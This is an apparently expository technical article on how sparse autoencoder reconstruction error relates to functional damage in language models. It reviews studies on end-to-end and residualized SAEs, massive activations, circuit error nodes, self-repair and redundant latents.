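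The certificate covers the whole reconstruction, so it doesn't give the functional cost of u alone. Applying the same method to a single direction would take an impractical amount of data, because the margin on ε depends on the largest possible loss difference, about 17 bits. Shrinking the margin to 0.0050 nats, the functional cost of the strong direction in the earlier example, would take about ten million sequences at 95 percent confidence. An ordinary confidence interval gives only an approximate guarantee but needs much less text, because it uses the observed spread of the differences, which is usually far smaller than 17 bits when only one direction changes.

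## Where has poor reconstruction been found to cost the model little?

Some SAEs reconstruct activations much less accurately than others but disturb the model's predictions no more. Most of the evidence compares whole vectors, so it doesn't show which directions an SAE can lose without affecting predictions. One study, however, measured both the reconstruction correlation and the effect of ablation along the same directions.

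### Training on the model's output

An ordinary SAE's loss compares the reconstruction x̂ with the activation x. In 2024, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* introduced end-to-end SAEs, whose loss compares the model's predictions instead. During training, the language model runs on x̂ with its own weights frozen, and the SAE learns to minimize

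L = KL divergence from the original predictions + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

This loss does not penalize the distance between x and x̂, so training does not push the SAE to use latents to represent a direction that has no effect on later layers.

The later layers might still reach the right prediction in an unusual way, for example through a transformation that the model normally uses for something else. To discourage this, a second version of the method, called the downstream version, adds the squared error at every later layer to the loss, but still not the error at the SAE's own layer.

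The experiments used the residual stream of GPT-2 small, with 46,080 latents per SAE. The table compares three SAEs for layer 6 that degraded the model's predictions by about the same amount. The last row leaves out the first token of each passage.

| | Ordinary | End-to-end | Downstream version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in cross-entropy (nats) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Active latents per token | 69 | 28 | 37 |
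| Length of x̂ relative to x | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.56 |

The end-to-end SAE returned vectors less than a third as long as the originals, yet damaged the model's performance no more than the ordinary SAE did. Shrinking all the projections by the same factor keeps their proportions the same, so GPT-2's layer normalization cancels most of the effect. Some remains because later layers add outputs of normal size to a stream that is now too short. Adding up V × A over all directions would overstate the damage from this kind of shrinkage. If an SAE shrank every activation to 0.31 of its length, r would be 1 along every direction, g would be 0.31 and V would be at least 0.48, so the sum would predict heavy damage.

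Shrinkage explains only part of the difference. Reconstructions from both output-trained SAEs also had significantly lower cosine similarity to the original activations than those from the ordinary SAE, which shrinkage alone would not cause. Rescaling the vectors before comparing them greatly improved the output-trained SAEs' explained variance, but the ordinary SAE still reconstructed its own layer best.

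If replacing the whole vector with the SAE's reconstruction barely worsens the model's predictions, that does not prove that the model ignores the values the SAE got wrong. With the plain end-to-end SAE, activations in later layers were also much further from the originals, which suggests that the model was computing similar predictions in a different way. Two such SAEs trained from different random seeds also learned quite different features. The downstream version is better evidence that the model ignores those values. Its error at layer 6 was larger than the ordinary SAE's, but their errors in later layers were extremely similar, and its features were stable across seeds.

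### The same direction measured both ways

Few experiments measure r and the ablation effect along the same direction. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* does so in an appendix, for principal components of GPT-2 small's activations just before layer 10. The first component points almost exactly towards the extreme activations at the first position of each passage. The downstream SAE had r = 0.996 along this component at the first position but only 0.262 at the others. The ordinary SAE reconstructed the component well at the other positions too.

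The experimenters then tested whether the model uses this component after the first position by replacing s at each later position with the value from another passage. This changed the predictions by a KL divergence of only 0.01, the smallest effect among the first 30 principal components. In this case, a low correlation coincided with a small ablation effect.

V × A gives a rough estimate of how much the poor reconstruction along this component raises cross-entropy. Resampling has about twice the effect of mean ablation, so A is about 0.005 nats. With r = 0.262, V is at least 0.93, so the rise is about 0.005 nats if the gain and the mean are right. That is about 3 percent of the 0.14-nat rise that the whole SAE causes. But this SAE's reconstructions were only a third as long as the originals at these positions, so its mean along the component could be far off and V much larger. Inserting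 the SAE's own values along the component would have settled the question, but the appendix reports only the resampling test. The effect could also be larger than average on end-of-text tokens, where values along this component are also unusually large.

The example also shows that the meaning of a low r depends on how the SAE was trained. The ordinary SAE kept the component because it contributes a lot to the squared error. A visual map of the two SAEs' decoder vectors had a cluster of latents pointing away from the component, with 593 from the ordinary SAE and only 2 from the downstream SAE. In an ordinary SAE, a low r often just reflects low variance. A downstream SAE is trained on the output, which pushes it to keep what affects the predictions, so a low r is weak evidence that the model makes little use of the direction. The evidence is weak because the SAE may have found another way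 to produce the same output.

This result comes from one layer of one small model. The weight on later-layer errors was also 50 times smaller at layer 10 than at layers 2 and 6, which may have made the component easier to drop.

### Later tests of output training

Later papers use the term "end-to-end" for slightly different losses. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses KL divergence alone and fixes the number of active latents. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) combines KL divergence with squared error at the SAE's layer.

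Karvonen isolated the effect of the squared-error term in one test, using an ordinary SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with about 65,000 latents and 80 active per token. Karvonen fine-tuned this SAE for 25 million tokens, once on both squared error and KL divergence and once on KL divergence alone. The two versions had almost the same validation loss, but the one trained only on KL divergence had a much larger squared error. This comparison is cleaner than the one on GPT-2 because both versions started from the same SAE and used the same number of active latents. It also measured error over whole vectors, so the directions that absorbed the extra error are unknown.

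The same study suggests that a small part of an ordinary SAE's error causes much of the damage. Fine-tuning on both terms reduced the rise in cross-entropy by 20 to 50 percent. Karvonen also tried leaving the SAE alone and adding a correction to its output:

x̂′ = x̂ + UVᵀx̂

Here U and V are matrices with far fewer columns than the activation has dimensions (this V is unrelated to the unexplained share). The correction can change the reconstruction only along the few directions spanned by U's columns, but it achieved about 60 percent of the improvement from fine-tuning. Most of the error must therefore have remained. The correction may not have restored the original values even along those few directions, because it was trained only to improve predictions and could have used those directions to offset errors elsewhere.

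The proportional effects that Engels and colleagues found are compatible with a few directions causing much of the damage, because each part of the error they tested mixes many directions.

Output training also has drawbacks. Karvonen found that SAEs trained on both terms from the start did worse than ordinary ones on several SAEBench tests, including some that measure how cleanly an SAE separates related concepts, despite similar cross-entropy. Karvonen suggests that training on consecutive tokens, which output training requires, may have hurt these SAEs. He also suggests that their features may be closer to what the model computes but harder to interpret. With 160 active latents per token, ordinary training also matched or slightly beat full end-to-end training on cross-entropy.

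### Leaving out what an earlier layer predicts

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, changed what the SAE reconstructs instead of how they score its output. Much of the residual stream at one layer is carried forward from earlier layers, so SAEs at several layers may learn the same information repeatedly. Their residualized SAEs avoid this by first fitting a linear map, plus a constant, that predicts a later layer's activation x₂ from an earlier one x₁. The later SAE learns only what the prediction misses. To rebuild the full activation, they add the SAE's output to the prediction from the earlier reconstruction:

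x̂₂ = Mx̂₁ + c + (output of the later SAE)

Poduval and colleagues trained SAEs on layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B, with 40 to 320 active latents each. The residualized SAEs explained less of the variance than ordinary SAEs, at 78 to 86 percent compared with 82 to 90 percent. The researchers then replaced the activations at all four layers with the SAEs' reconstructions. When every SAE received activations from an unmodified run of the model, the residualized SAEs gave lower cross-entropy than the ordinary ones at every sparsity level. With 320 active latents, their cross-entropy was 2.40, compared with 2.26 for the original model.

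That test is less independent of reconstruction accuracy than it seems. The layers after 18 depend only on the residual stream at that point, so the replacement at layer 18 overwrites the effects of the three earlier ones. The residualized reconstruction at layer 18 also uses the codes of all four SAEs, so it can draw on four times as many active latents as the ordinary one. The explained variance figures appear to pool the four layers. If so, the residualized SAEs could be worse overall but better at layer 18, which determines the result.

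In a more realistic test, each SAE received activations that the earlier replacements had altered. On Pythia, ordinary SAEs did better when very few latents were active, and residualized ones did better when 160 or 320 were active. On Gemma-2-9B, Poduval and colleagues tried three sets of four to seven layers, all between layers 2 and 26, with 160 active latents per SAE. Residualized SAEs raised cross-entropy by 0.74 to 1.09 nats, and ordinary ones raised it by 1.59 to 2.37.

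Poduval and colleagues conclude that residualized SAEs devote more of their capacity to directions involved in the next layer's computation. The extra latents are a simpler explanation. An ordinary SAE must compress the whole stream again at each selected layer, while a residualized SAE receives the carried-forward part through the linear map. Comparing the two kinds of SAE at the same total number of latents would help separate these explanations. The study did not measure r or A along any single direction, so it does not identify which directions the residualized SAEs lost.

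### When the reconstruction predicts better than the original

ScopeSAE, a design by Zeng and colleagues, lowered cross-entropy on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by 0.20 nats, although its reconstructions are less accurate than those of an ordinary SAE that keeps the k largest latents. Its normalized squared error is 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the ordinary SAE.

ScopeSAE minimizes squared reconstruction error, and the model's output affects training only through the choice of layer. For each token, the method computes the gradient of the correct next token's log probability with respect to the activation at each of layers 3 to 11. It then takes the dot product of each gradient with that layer's activation and picks the layer with the highest result. One SAE learns to reconstruct the chosen activations from all these layers.

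Zeng and colleagues claim that the SAE mostly discards what is irrelevant to the prediction. To support this, they measured the angle between the reconstruction error and the gradient. Random vectors in this model's 2,048 dimensions are already nearly perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine of 0.0176 (about 89.0 degrees). The error averaged 0.0103 (about 89.4 degrees), so roughly a third as much of its squared length lies along the gradient as chance would predict. The original activation averaged 0.0329 and the reconstruction 0.0420, both higher than for random vectors.

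Zeng and colleagues report these angles only for their own design, ScopeSAE, so it is unclear whether an ordinary SAE would also have a low value. Random vectors are a poor substitute for an ordinary SAE's error because activations vary much more along some directions than others. The gradient also changes from token to token, so a low average cosine between the error and the gradient does not show how much error lies along any fixed direction u.

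They also split each error into a part parallel to the gradient and a part perpendicular to it, and added each back to the reconstruction:

| Activation | Cross-entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 3.778 |
| Reconstruction plus parallel error | 3.667 |
| Reconstruction plus perpendicular error | 4.108 |

Restoring the parallel part improved the predictions, so the SAE had lost something useful there. Restoring the perpendicular part made them worse by 0.33 nats, which Zeng and colleagues take as proof that removing it caused the improvement. But adding both parts back recovers the original activation, whose cross-entropy is about 0.20 nats higher than the reconstruction's. If the parallel part lowers cross-entropy by 0.11 nats and the two effects simply add up, the perpendicular part must raise it by about 0.31, so an increase of about this size was expected.

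The test also shows that the perpendicular part of what the SAE removed affects the model's predictions, even though restoring it made them worse on average. A small step at right angles to the gradient barely changes the probability of the correct next token. Restoring this part changed cross-entropy by 0.33 nats, so the error must either be too large for the gradient to predict its effect or affect predictions at later tokens, which this gradient does not cover.

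The model's output changed a great deal, as measured by KL divergence. Zeng and colleagues report a value of 495 for ScopeSAE and 109 for the ordinary SAE. Their description of the calculation suggests that these are totals per passage, which for 512-token passages would be about 1 nat per token for ScopeSAE and 0.2 for the ordinary SAE. ScopeSAE is worse than the ordinary SAE on both squared error and KL divergence, and better only on cross-entropy. Because the effect on the model is defined as a change in its output, this is not a case of poor reconstruction with little effect.

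Zeng and colleagues attribute the higher KL divergence to sharper predictions. ScopeSAE lowered cross-entropy by 0.44 nats where the original model's top choice was correct and raised it by 0.14 nats where that choice was wrong, which is consistent with the model becoming more confident in its guesses. But sharpening of that average size probably explains only part of the divergence. With two possible tokens, raising the correct one's probability from 0.5 to 0.775 lowers cross-entropy by 0.44 nats but gives a KL divergence of only 0.18 nats.

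Cross-entropy still fell by 0.21 nats when Zeng and colleagues chose layers using the model's own top prediction instead of the true next token, so the drop does not seem to come from leaking the correct answer through the choice of layer. Choosing layers this way was not enough by itself, because it raised cross-entropy by 0.08 nats when applied to separate ordinary SAEs, one for each layer.

The advantage disappeared when they trained the decoder to match the original model's predictions. Another 20 million tokens of training with a KL term in the loss cut the KL divergence from 495 to 98, but cross-entropy rose from 0.20 nats below the original model's to 0.07 nats above it. Of the four models tested, Qwen2.5-0.5B had both the largest improvement in cross-entropy, 1.15 nats, and the largest KL divergence, 851.

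## Where does a well-reconstructed activation still lose function?

Even when a reconstruction is close to the original activation, replacing the original activation with it can change the model's output more than the distance would suggest. This can happen because the error lies along directions to which the model is sensitive, or because the component along one direction is so large that it dominates the score and errors in other directions barely affect it.

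### SAE errors compared with random errors

In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors do more damage than random errors of the same size, an experiment Lee and Heimersheim later repeated. For each token, Gurnee measured the distance between GPT-2 small's residual stream activation and its SAE reconstruction, then replaced the activation with a random point at the same distance, which gives the same squared error. Averaged over two million tokens, the SAE reconstructions changed the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence, 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer.

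Neither shrinkage nor the build-up of errors across a passage explained the gap. Build-up might affect SAEs more because their errors at different tokens are similar. But when Gurnee replaced the activation at only one token per passage, the SAE's reconstruction still changed the prediction there more than twice as much as the random point did. The gap was smaller for SAEs trained on attention outputs, where the ratio ranged from 0.9 to 1.7.

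Random points are a weak comparison because models tend to respond more strongly to changes along directions in which their activations naturally vary. A random error spreads evenly over all 768 dimensions of the stream, while an SAE's error is the part of a real activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so it probably lies mostly along those high-variance directions.

Suppose a stream has 100 dimensions, and the model responds equally to ten of them and not at all to the other 90. Suppose those ten hold 40 percent of the activations' variance. A random error has about 10 percent of its squared length in those ten dimensions, while an error of the same length that is spread across dimensions like the activations' variance has 40 percent. By the quadratic formula, the second error does four times as much damage. That is within Gurnee's range, even though this imaginary SAE's only flaw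 is the size of its error.

Lee and Heimersheim therefore used covariance-matched noise instead. They moved the original activation a distance equal to the length of the SAE's error, in the direction of the difference between two random vectors with the same covariance as real activations. A second version used the difference between two real activations from other tokens, which is also a sum of features if activations are sums of features.

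The original gap reappeared when reconstructions from the same SAEs that Gurnee used were compared with evenly spread noise. Most of the gap disappeared against either of the new baselines. At layer 6, SAEs with different levels of sparsity did nearly the same average damage as the covariance-matched noise.

Agreement with the new baseline varied considerably between layers, and Lee and Heimersheim do not explain why. They also compared averages, while Gurnee's results varied greatly from token to token. Some reconstructions did damage typical of 500 random points for the same token, and others did far more. An SAE could therefore match the new baseline on average and still lose something vital on a few tokens.

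Using the better baseline also does not change how much SAE errors damage the model's performance. Under that baseline, SAE errors are about as harmful as other activation-like displacements of the same length, and evenly spread noise is unusually harmless. Two replacements with equal squared error can therefore still differ severalfold in how much damage they do, which was Gurnee's practical point.

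Lee and Heimersheim also stretched the error vectors beyond their actual length. For ordinary SAEs, the divergence grew along roughly the same curve as for the covariance-matched noise, and it grew faster for sparser SAEs. For SAEs trained on the model's output, the errors had little effect up to a length of about 50, but the effect then rose steeply. For comparison, two real activations at this layer are about 82 apart on average. So even along the directions that these SAEs reconstruct poorly, an error that has little effect at one size may have a large effect at twice that size.

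### One direction that dominates the score

Massive activations (enormous values at a few tokens) concentrate most of the variance in the first principal component, so a good overall score can coexist with large errors elsewhere. Delisle and Tan show this by reducing the weighted average for the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) to two terms, one for that component and one for everything else:

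FVU = wV₁ + (1 − w)FVUᵣ

Here w is the component's share of the total variance, V₁ is the fraction of the component's variance that the SAE leaves unexplained, and FVUᵣ is the same fraction for the remaining variance. If the SAE reconstructs the component almost perfectly, the first term is close to zero and FVUᵣ ≈ FVU/(1 − w).

In the middle of GPT-2 small, the first component's share of the variance, w, is 0.9685, so the other 767 directions together hold only 3.15 percent. The SAEs' overall FVU is 0.00443, so they explain 99.6 percent of the variance. But they leave 14 percent of the variance outside the first component unexplained (0.00443 / 0.0315 = 0.141), about 32 times the overall figure. An SAE that rebuilt the first component and replaced everything else with its average would still explain 96.9 percent of the total variance.

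The approximation held to within 0.2 percent in every model Delisle and Tan measured. They summarize the SAEs as leaving 12 to 33 percent of the variance outside the first component unexplained. The table lists five of the models and the rise in cross-entropy when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

| Model | Variance on first component | Unexplained overall | Unexplained outside it | Rise in cross-entropy (nats) |
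|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33% | 0.115 |
| GPT-2 small | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14% | 0.081 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.3% | 28% | 0.238 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.0% | 11% | 0.176 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 22% | 0.080 |

The Gemma SAEs have 180 times the overall unexplained variance of the Qwen SAEs, but the Qwen reconstruction raises cross-entropy by 44 percent more. Unexplained variance outside the first component doesn't reliably predict the rise in cross-entropy across models either. Of the nine models for which Delisle and Tan report both measures, Pythia-70M has the lowest unexplained variance outside the first component but the second-highest rise in cross-entropy. Models differ in how strongly they respond to error, so comparisons of SAEs for the same model are more informative.

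Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on activations with the first component removed, then added the exact component back before the model continued. In Qwen, where this method had the largest effect on the remaining error, it also reduced the rise in cross-entropy by 44 percent, from 0.115 to 0.065 nats. The ordinary SAE already reconstructed the first component almost perfectly, so most of the improvement presumably came from the other directions.

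Competition from the first component was heaviest on a small share of tokens. On the 1.9 percent of Qwen's tokens with the longest activation vectors, about 63 of the ordinary SAE's 64 active latents had decoder vectors partly aligned with the first component. The SAE's squared error outside that component was 18 times as large on these tokens as on the others. Supplying the component separately cut that error by 88 percent on the long-vector tokens and by 15 percent on the others.

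Choosing an SAE by total variance explained can favor one that reconstructs the activation less accurately outside the first component. Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs on whitened Qwen activations, which are rescaled so that directions have roughly equal variance. Compared with the ordinary SAE, whitening lowered the error outside the first component by 39 percent but made the total error 2.4 times as large.

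The same problem can inflate the correlation along a direction nearly perpendicular to the first component. A random direction in Qwen's 3,584-dimensional stream typically makes an angle of about 89 degrees with that component, a cosine of only 0.017. But the first component varies so much that this slight overlap accounts for about 99.9 percent of the variance of s. Principal components are uncorrelated, so an SAE that reconstructed only the first one would have r = √0.9989 = 0.9994 along the random direction.

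To avoid this, a researcher can subtract from u its component along the first principal component, rescale the result to length one, and compute r again. If an SAE has g = r and leaves a third of the variance along the new direction unexplained, r is √0.67, or 0.82. On the uncorrected direction, r could be 0.9994 even if the SAE lost all of that variance.

The problem does not affect every published SAE. Delisle and Tan calculated the ratio of unexplained variance outside the first component to the overall figure for several public collections. The median ratio was 1.02 to 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, and 99 for Qwen Scope. Preprocessing explains much of the difference. OpenAI's SAEs rescale each activation before encoding it, and one of them has a ratio of 1.03 in the rescaled space but 10.9 in the original space. Qwen Scope's developers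 excluded activations of extreme length from training. When Delisle and Tan also excluded them from testing, the ratio fell to about 1.03.

### Large ablation effects caused by the SAE itself

Massive activations also distort ablation tests on single latents. When many partly aligned latents together reconstruct the first component, their contributions in other directions cancel out. Removing one latent disrupts this cancellation and moves the reconstruction away from the original activation in those directions.

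Delisle and Tan tested this on the 50 latents in each SAE whose removal raised cross-entropy most. They removed only the part of each latent's contribution at right angles to the first component. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, this did 88 to 100 percent as much damage as removing the whole latent. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 latents had no close match in an SAE trained from a different random seed. Their large effects reflect how a particular SAE happened to divide up the component, not what the language model uses.

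An editing task gave the same result. Delisle and Tan chose five of the top 50 latents and copied their values from one sentence into another to try to switch the model's preferred verb between "is" and "are". In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, this never worked. After they excluded latents aligned with the first component from the ranking, it worked 9, 32 and 4 percent of the time, respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, where the first component holds less of the variance, the edit worked about 65 percent of the time with either ranking.

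### Error vectors in a circuit

Tests on a specific task can show what an SAE's error contributes to the model's computation. A sparse feature circuit is a graph of the latents that affect one kind of prediction. Because the latents don't reproduce the activations exactly, the graph also includes each layer's error vector as a separate node.

Experimenters examined these error nodes in 2025, using published SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb must agree with "girls" and not with "assistants". They scored each altered model by its faithfulness:

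faithfulness = (m − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀)

Here m is the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one in the altered model, m₁ is the same difference in the original model, and m₀ is the difference when every node in the graph takes its average value. A score of 1 means the altered model does as well as the original.

The score is unstable when m₁ and m₀ are close, because the denominator is then near zero. The experimenters therefore kept only the prompts on which the original model was confident, 16,433 out of about 50,500. On these prompts, the faithfulness of one circuit with about a thousand nodes was 0.53, down from 0.83 on the full set, so the unfiltered average had made the circuit look much more complete than it was.

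Next, they replaced the residual-stream error vectors at the last token with their averages in every layer except the final two, and faithfulness fell to 0.13. The latents in those layers account for most of the activations' variance, but they could not support the task without the errors.

Restoring a few latents in later layers undid the damage. Giving the 25 most influential latents in layer 18 their original values raised the score to about 0.6, and doing the same in layers 18 and 19 raised it to roughly 0.8. Restoring three latents in each of layers 16 to 21 was enough for a full recovery. This suggests that the error vectors carry information that the model uses to compute the subject's number, and that the SAEs in later layers capture the result.

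The location of the damage fits this account. When the experimenters averaged the errors in four consecutive layers at a time, task performance fell most for layers 14 to 17 and changed very little from layer 18 onward. In the early and middle layers, averaging the errors reduced performance more than averaging latents with a similar estimated influence.

It is less clear why the earlier SAEs miss this information. The model may build some features gradually over several layers, in a form that no single layer's SAE can represent. Alternatively, the earlier SAEs may lack latents for ordinary features, or the errors may contain redundant versions of features that appear elsewhere. The experiments can't separate these explanations, and restoring later latents could also bypass a second route through the errors. The test covered one grammatical task in one model. It also altered up to 24 layers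 at once, so it doesn't measure how much function any single SAE loses.

An SAE can explain most of the variance at each layer while its errors contain information that a particular task needs. General text contains few sentences that involve such a task, so losing this information would raise average cross-entropy only slightly.

### Predicting the effects of several latents

Researchers often use SAEs to explain a prediction by adding up the effects of individual latents. This can fail even when reconstruction is accurate, because later layers can respond to combinations of latents. Suppose a later layer raises an output by 1 only when two latents are both present. If each latent is present half the time, independently of the other, the best additive prediction leaves a third of the output's variance unexplained, even if the SAE reconstructs the activation perfectly.

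*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* measures this leftover share, called the additivity residual. For each prompt, the experimenters took the 16 most active latents and removed random subsets of their contributions from the original activation. They fitted an additive model to the output on 256 subsets and tested it on 128 others. Across six tasks and three language models, the median residual was between 1.5 and 8.2 percent, so adding up the latents' individual effects predicted most of the variation in the output. In earlier layers, the residual was often between 10 and 30 percent.

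Across the six Gemma-3 1B SAEs, the additivity residual tracked mistakes in predicting joint effects better than unexplained variance, which had barely tracked them. These mistakes were measured in two ways. Sign error is how often the additive model predicted a change in the wrong direction. Selection regret is how much worse the output was for the subset the additive model ranked highest than for the best subset available, as a share of the full range. The table gives rank correlations over 1,800 measurements per task.

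| Task | FVU and sign error | FVU and selection regret | Residual and sign error | Residual and selection regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | −0.080 | 0.011 | 0.269 | 0.220 |
| Subject–verb agreement | −0.114 | 0.005 | 0.430 | 0.235 |
| Identifying the indirect object | −0.013 | 0.028 | 0.396 | 0.199 |

In the cases where the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was even slightly related to sign errors, worse reconstruction went with fewer errors. A low FVU is therefore no assurance that the effects of individual latents will add up.

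This result is less surprising given the experiment's design. Every intervention started from the original activation and kept the SAE's reconstruction error, so the model still had access to whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. The near-zero correlations therefore don't show how much damage the error does when the reconstruction replaces the activation. The additivity residual also has an advantage in the comparison because it already measures how badly the additive model fits.

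### Latents that match a feature but do not respond to it

A latent can also point in a feature's direction without carrying that feature's signal. Bal (2026), *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this in a toy network that compresses 32 artificial features into 8 dimensions and keeps only 22 of them. Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activations and matched each feature to the latent with the most similar decoder vector, ignoring sign.

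In the better of two SAEs, all 22 features had a match with an absolute cosine of at least 0.9. But two of the matched latents, both with absolute cosines above 0.999, were never active in 500 samples containing the matched feature, so removing them had no effect. The toy network had stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions, and each of these latents responded to only one member of a pair. Since a latent's activity can't be negative, it stayed at zero when the other member was present.

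The SAE may still have kept those features, because other latents may have reconstructed the values on that side of the axis. In that case, r could be high even though the matched latent did nothing. Bal's test shows that the cosine with a decoder vector can't replace measuring the projection ŝ or the effect of an intervention.

Bal also tested a deliberately poor SAE. In the first run, 17 of its 22 matched latents were inactive when their feature was present. According to the abstract, these features had passed the 0.9 threshold, but only one of the 17 did in the detailed results. After Bal retrained the SAE with tighter controls, 18 features passed the threshold and 3 of their latents were inactive.

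In a small check on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, only 7 of 83 hand-written concepts had a latent that matched above the threshold, and one of those seven latents was inactive. The inactive latent shows that the problem can occur in a language model, but seven matches are far too few to estimate how common it is.

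## When does a small ablation effect fail to show that a direction is dispensable?

An ablation effect A near zero means that removing the variation along u barely changes the model's output, on the text tested and with the rest of the activation intact. But an SAE also disturbs the rest of the activation, and researchers may run it on other kinds of text or want the signal for something other than reproducing the output. Any one of these can make losing the direction matter, even when A is small.

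### Signals with a second copy

Suppose two directions carry the same yes-or-no signal, and a later layer responds if the value along either one is above a threshold. Losing the response raises the loss by 2 nats. Removing the variation along one direction doesn't change the loss, because the other still triggers the response, so A is zero for both. An SAE that loses both directions raises the loss by 2 nats, even though V × A is zero along each. Adding the quadratic cross term doesn't correct the estimate, because the output is flat around the original activation, which makes every term in the formula zero.

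GPT-2 small has such backups for identifying indirect objects. If Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model should predict "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, help write the correct name to the output. The correct name's logit exceeds the other name's by 2.57. Gong, Lu and colleagues report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) that removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

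Researchers call this compensation self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* described it in 2023 for whole attention layers during factual recall. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and would be an obvious cause of backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the tests to individual heads and the full range of pretraining text. Self-repair appeared in many later layers of different models, but it was imperfect and noisy, and its amount varied from head to head.

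Gong and colleagues prove that studying components one at a time in the intact model can't always find the backups. A perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, the same derivatives and the same ablation effect of zero as a component that does nothing. The two differ only once the primary components are gone. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each component's ablation effect twice:

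backup score = (effect with the primary components removed) − (effect with them present)

The effect here is the average of vᵀFv, where v is the change in the logits and F is the Fisher information matrix from the formula for f. On the indirect-object task, this score ranked a documented backup head above another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for ordinary single ablation. The figure fell to about 40 percent when other sets of three heads that did similar damage were removed first. The backups therefore respond to the loss of these particular heads rather than to disruption in general.

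The same comparison works for directions. The relevant background is then an SAE's other errors, so restoring s to the full reconstruction can reveal a loss that ablating u in the original activation does not.

A can still be a good guide to how much an SAE harms the model's performance, even when the model self-repairs. If the backup is in a later layer and reads directions that the SAE reconstructs well, it will compensate for the SAE's error along u just as it compensates for ablation. A is misleading when the SAE also damages the backup's input. Inserting SAEs at several layers at once makes this more likely, because a later SAE may lose the signal that a backup has restored.

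### Signals with a counterweight

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that apparent self-repair can come from components that already oppose the signal in the intact model, rather than from a backup that switches on after the ablation. Removing the signal also removes the opposition, so the output changes less than the signal's direct contribution would suggest.

They tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using pairs of true and false statements that differ in one fact. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the total effect on the model's true-or-false verdict. The researchers moved these neurons from their original value (λ = 1) through a neutral midpoint (λ = 0) to the value from the opposite statement (λ = −1). At each step, they measured how much each later component supported the correct verdict.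 They found that this contribution follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the neurons, and a negative γ marks a counterweight. The contribution of a backup that switches on would stay flat until the signal became weak enough, then rise. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. Of the 81 components that the neurons could influence, 52 were counterweights, 16 reinforced the signal, and 13 had no clear slope. Ahmad and colleagues selected components that write words related to truth or falsity, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Some of the repair in that circuit therefore seems to be proportional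 to the change in the signal, rather than switching on at a threshold.

Because of this distinction, experimenters should measure A at the SAE's own layer. Suppose a signal adds 2 to the correct answer's logit, and a later layer responds to the signal by subtracting 1.5. Removing the signal before that layer lowers the logit by only 0.5, which is the signal's net contribution. An SAE at the same point would do the same damage if it lost the signal. After the later layer, the residual stream contains both the signal and the response to it. If they lie along different directions, an SAE there could lose the signal and keep the response, which would lower the logit by 2. An ablation effect measured at the earlier point would greatly understate this drop.

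### A component spread over many latents

An SAE can create redundancy by representing the same information in hundreds of latents. In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues looked for information that sparse codes represent inefficiently. They trained SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B alongside a linear path that compresses the activation to 24 numbers and expands them again. All 24 can be active on every token, so the path can absorb structure that a sparse code would have to spread over many latents. Adding the path reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84 percent.

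They then compared three ablations:

| Removed | Factor by which cross-entropy rose |
|---|---|
| The component that the second path learned | 7.5 |
| The top 24 principal components | 2.8 |
| The 787 sparse latents best aligned with the learned component | 2.9 |

The learned component also carried the topic of exam questions from the MMLU dataset. Removing the component cut topic classification accuracy from 98.7 percent to chance, while ablating 2,048 topic-aligned latents left accuracy almost unchanged. Deng and colleagues conclude that the sparse dictionary encodes the topic redundantly. An experimenter who ablated only those latents might therefore have wrongly concluded that the information in them was dispensable.

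The gap between 7.5 and 2.8 is surprising because the two subspaces are nearly identical geometrically. The gap may arise because the small difference between them includes a direction to which the model is very sensitive. Two 24-dimensional subspaces that share 23 directions overlap by 96 percent on average, but the remaining direction could have a much larger f than the others.

Some of the damage may also come from giving later layers misleading input, rather than from removing information they need. Delisle and Tan measured a cross-entropy of 3.0 nats for the intact Gemma-2-2B. If the baseline here was similar, a 7.5-fold increase would bring it to about 22 nats, far above the 12.5 nats for uniform guessing over Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens. A model that only lacked information should do no worse than uniform guessing, so the ablated model must have been confidently wrong.

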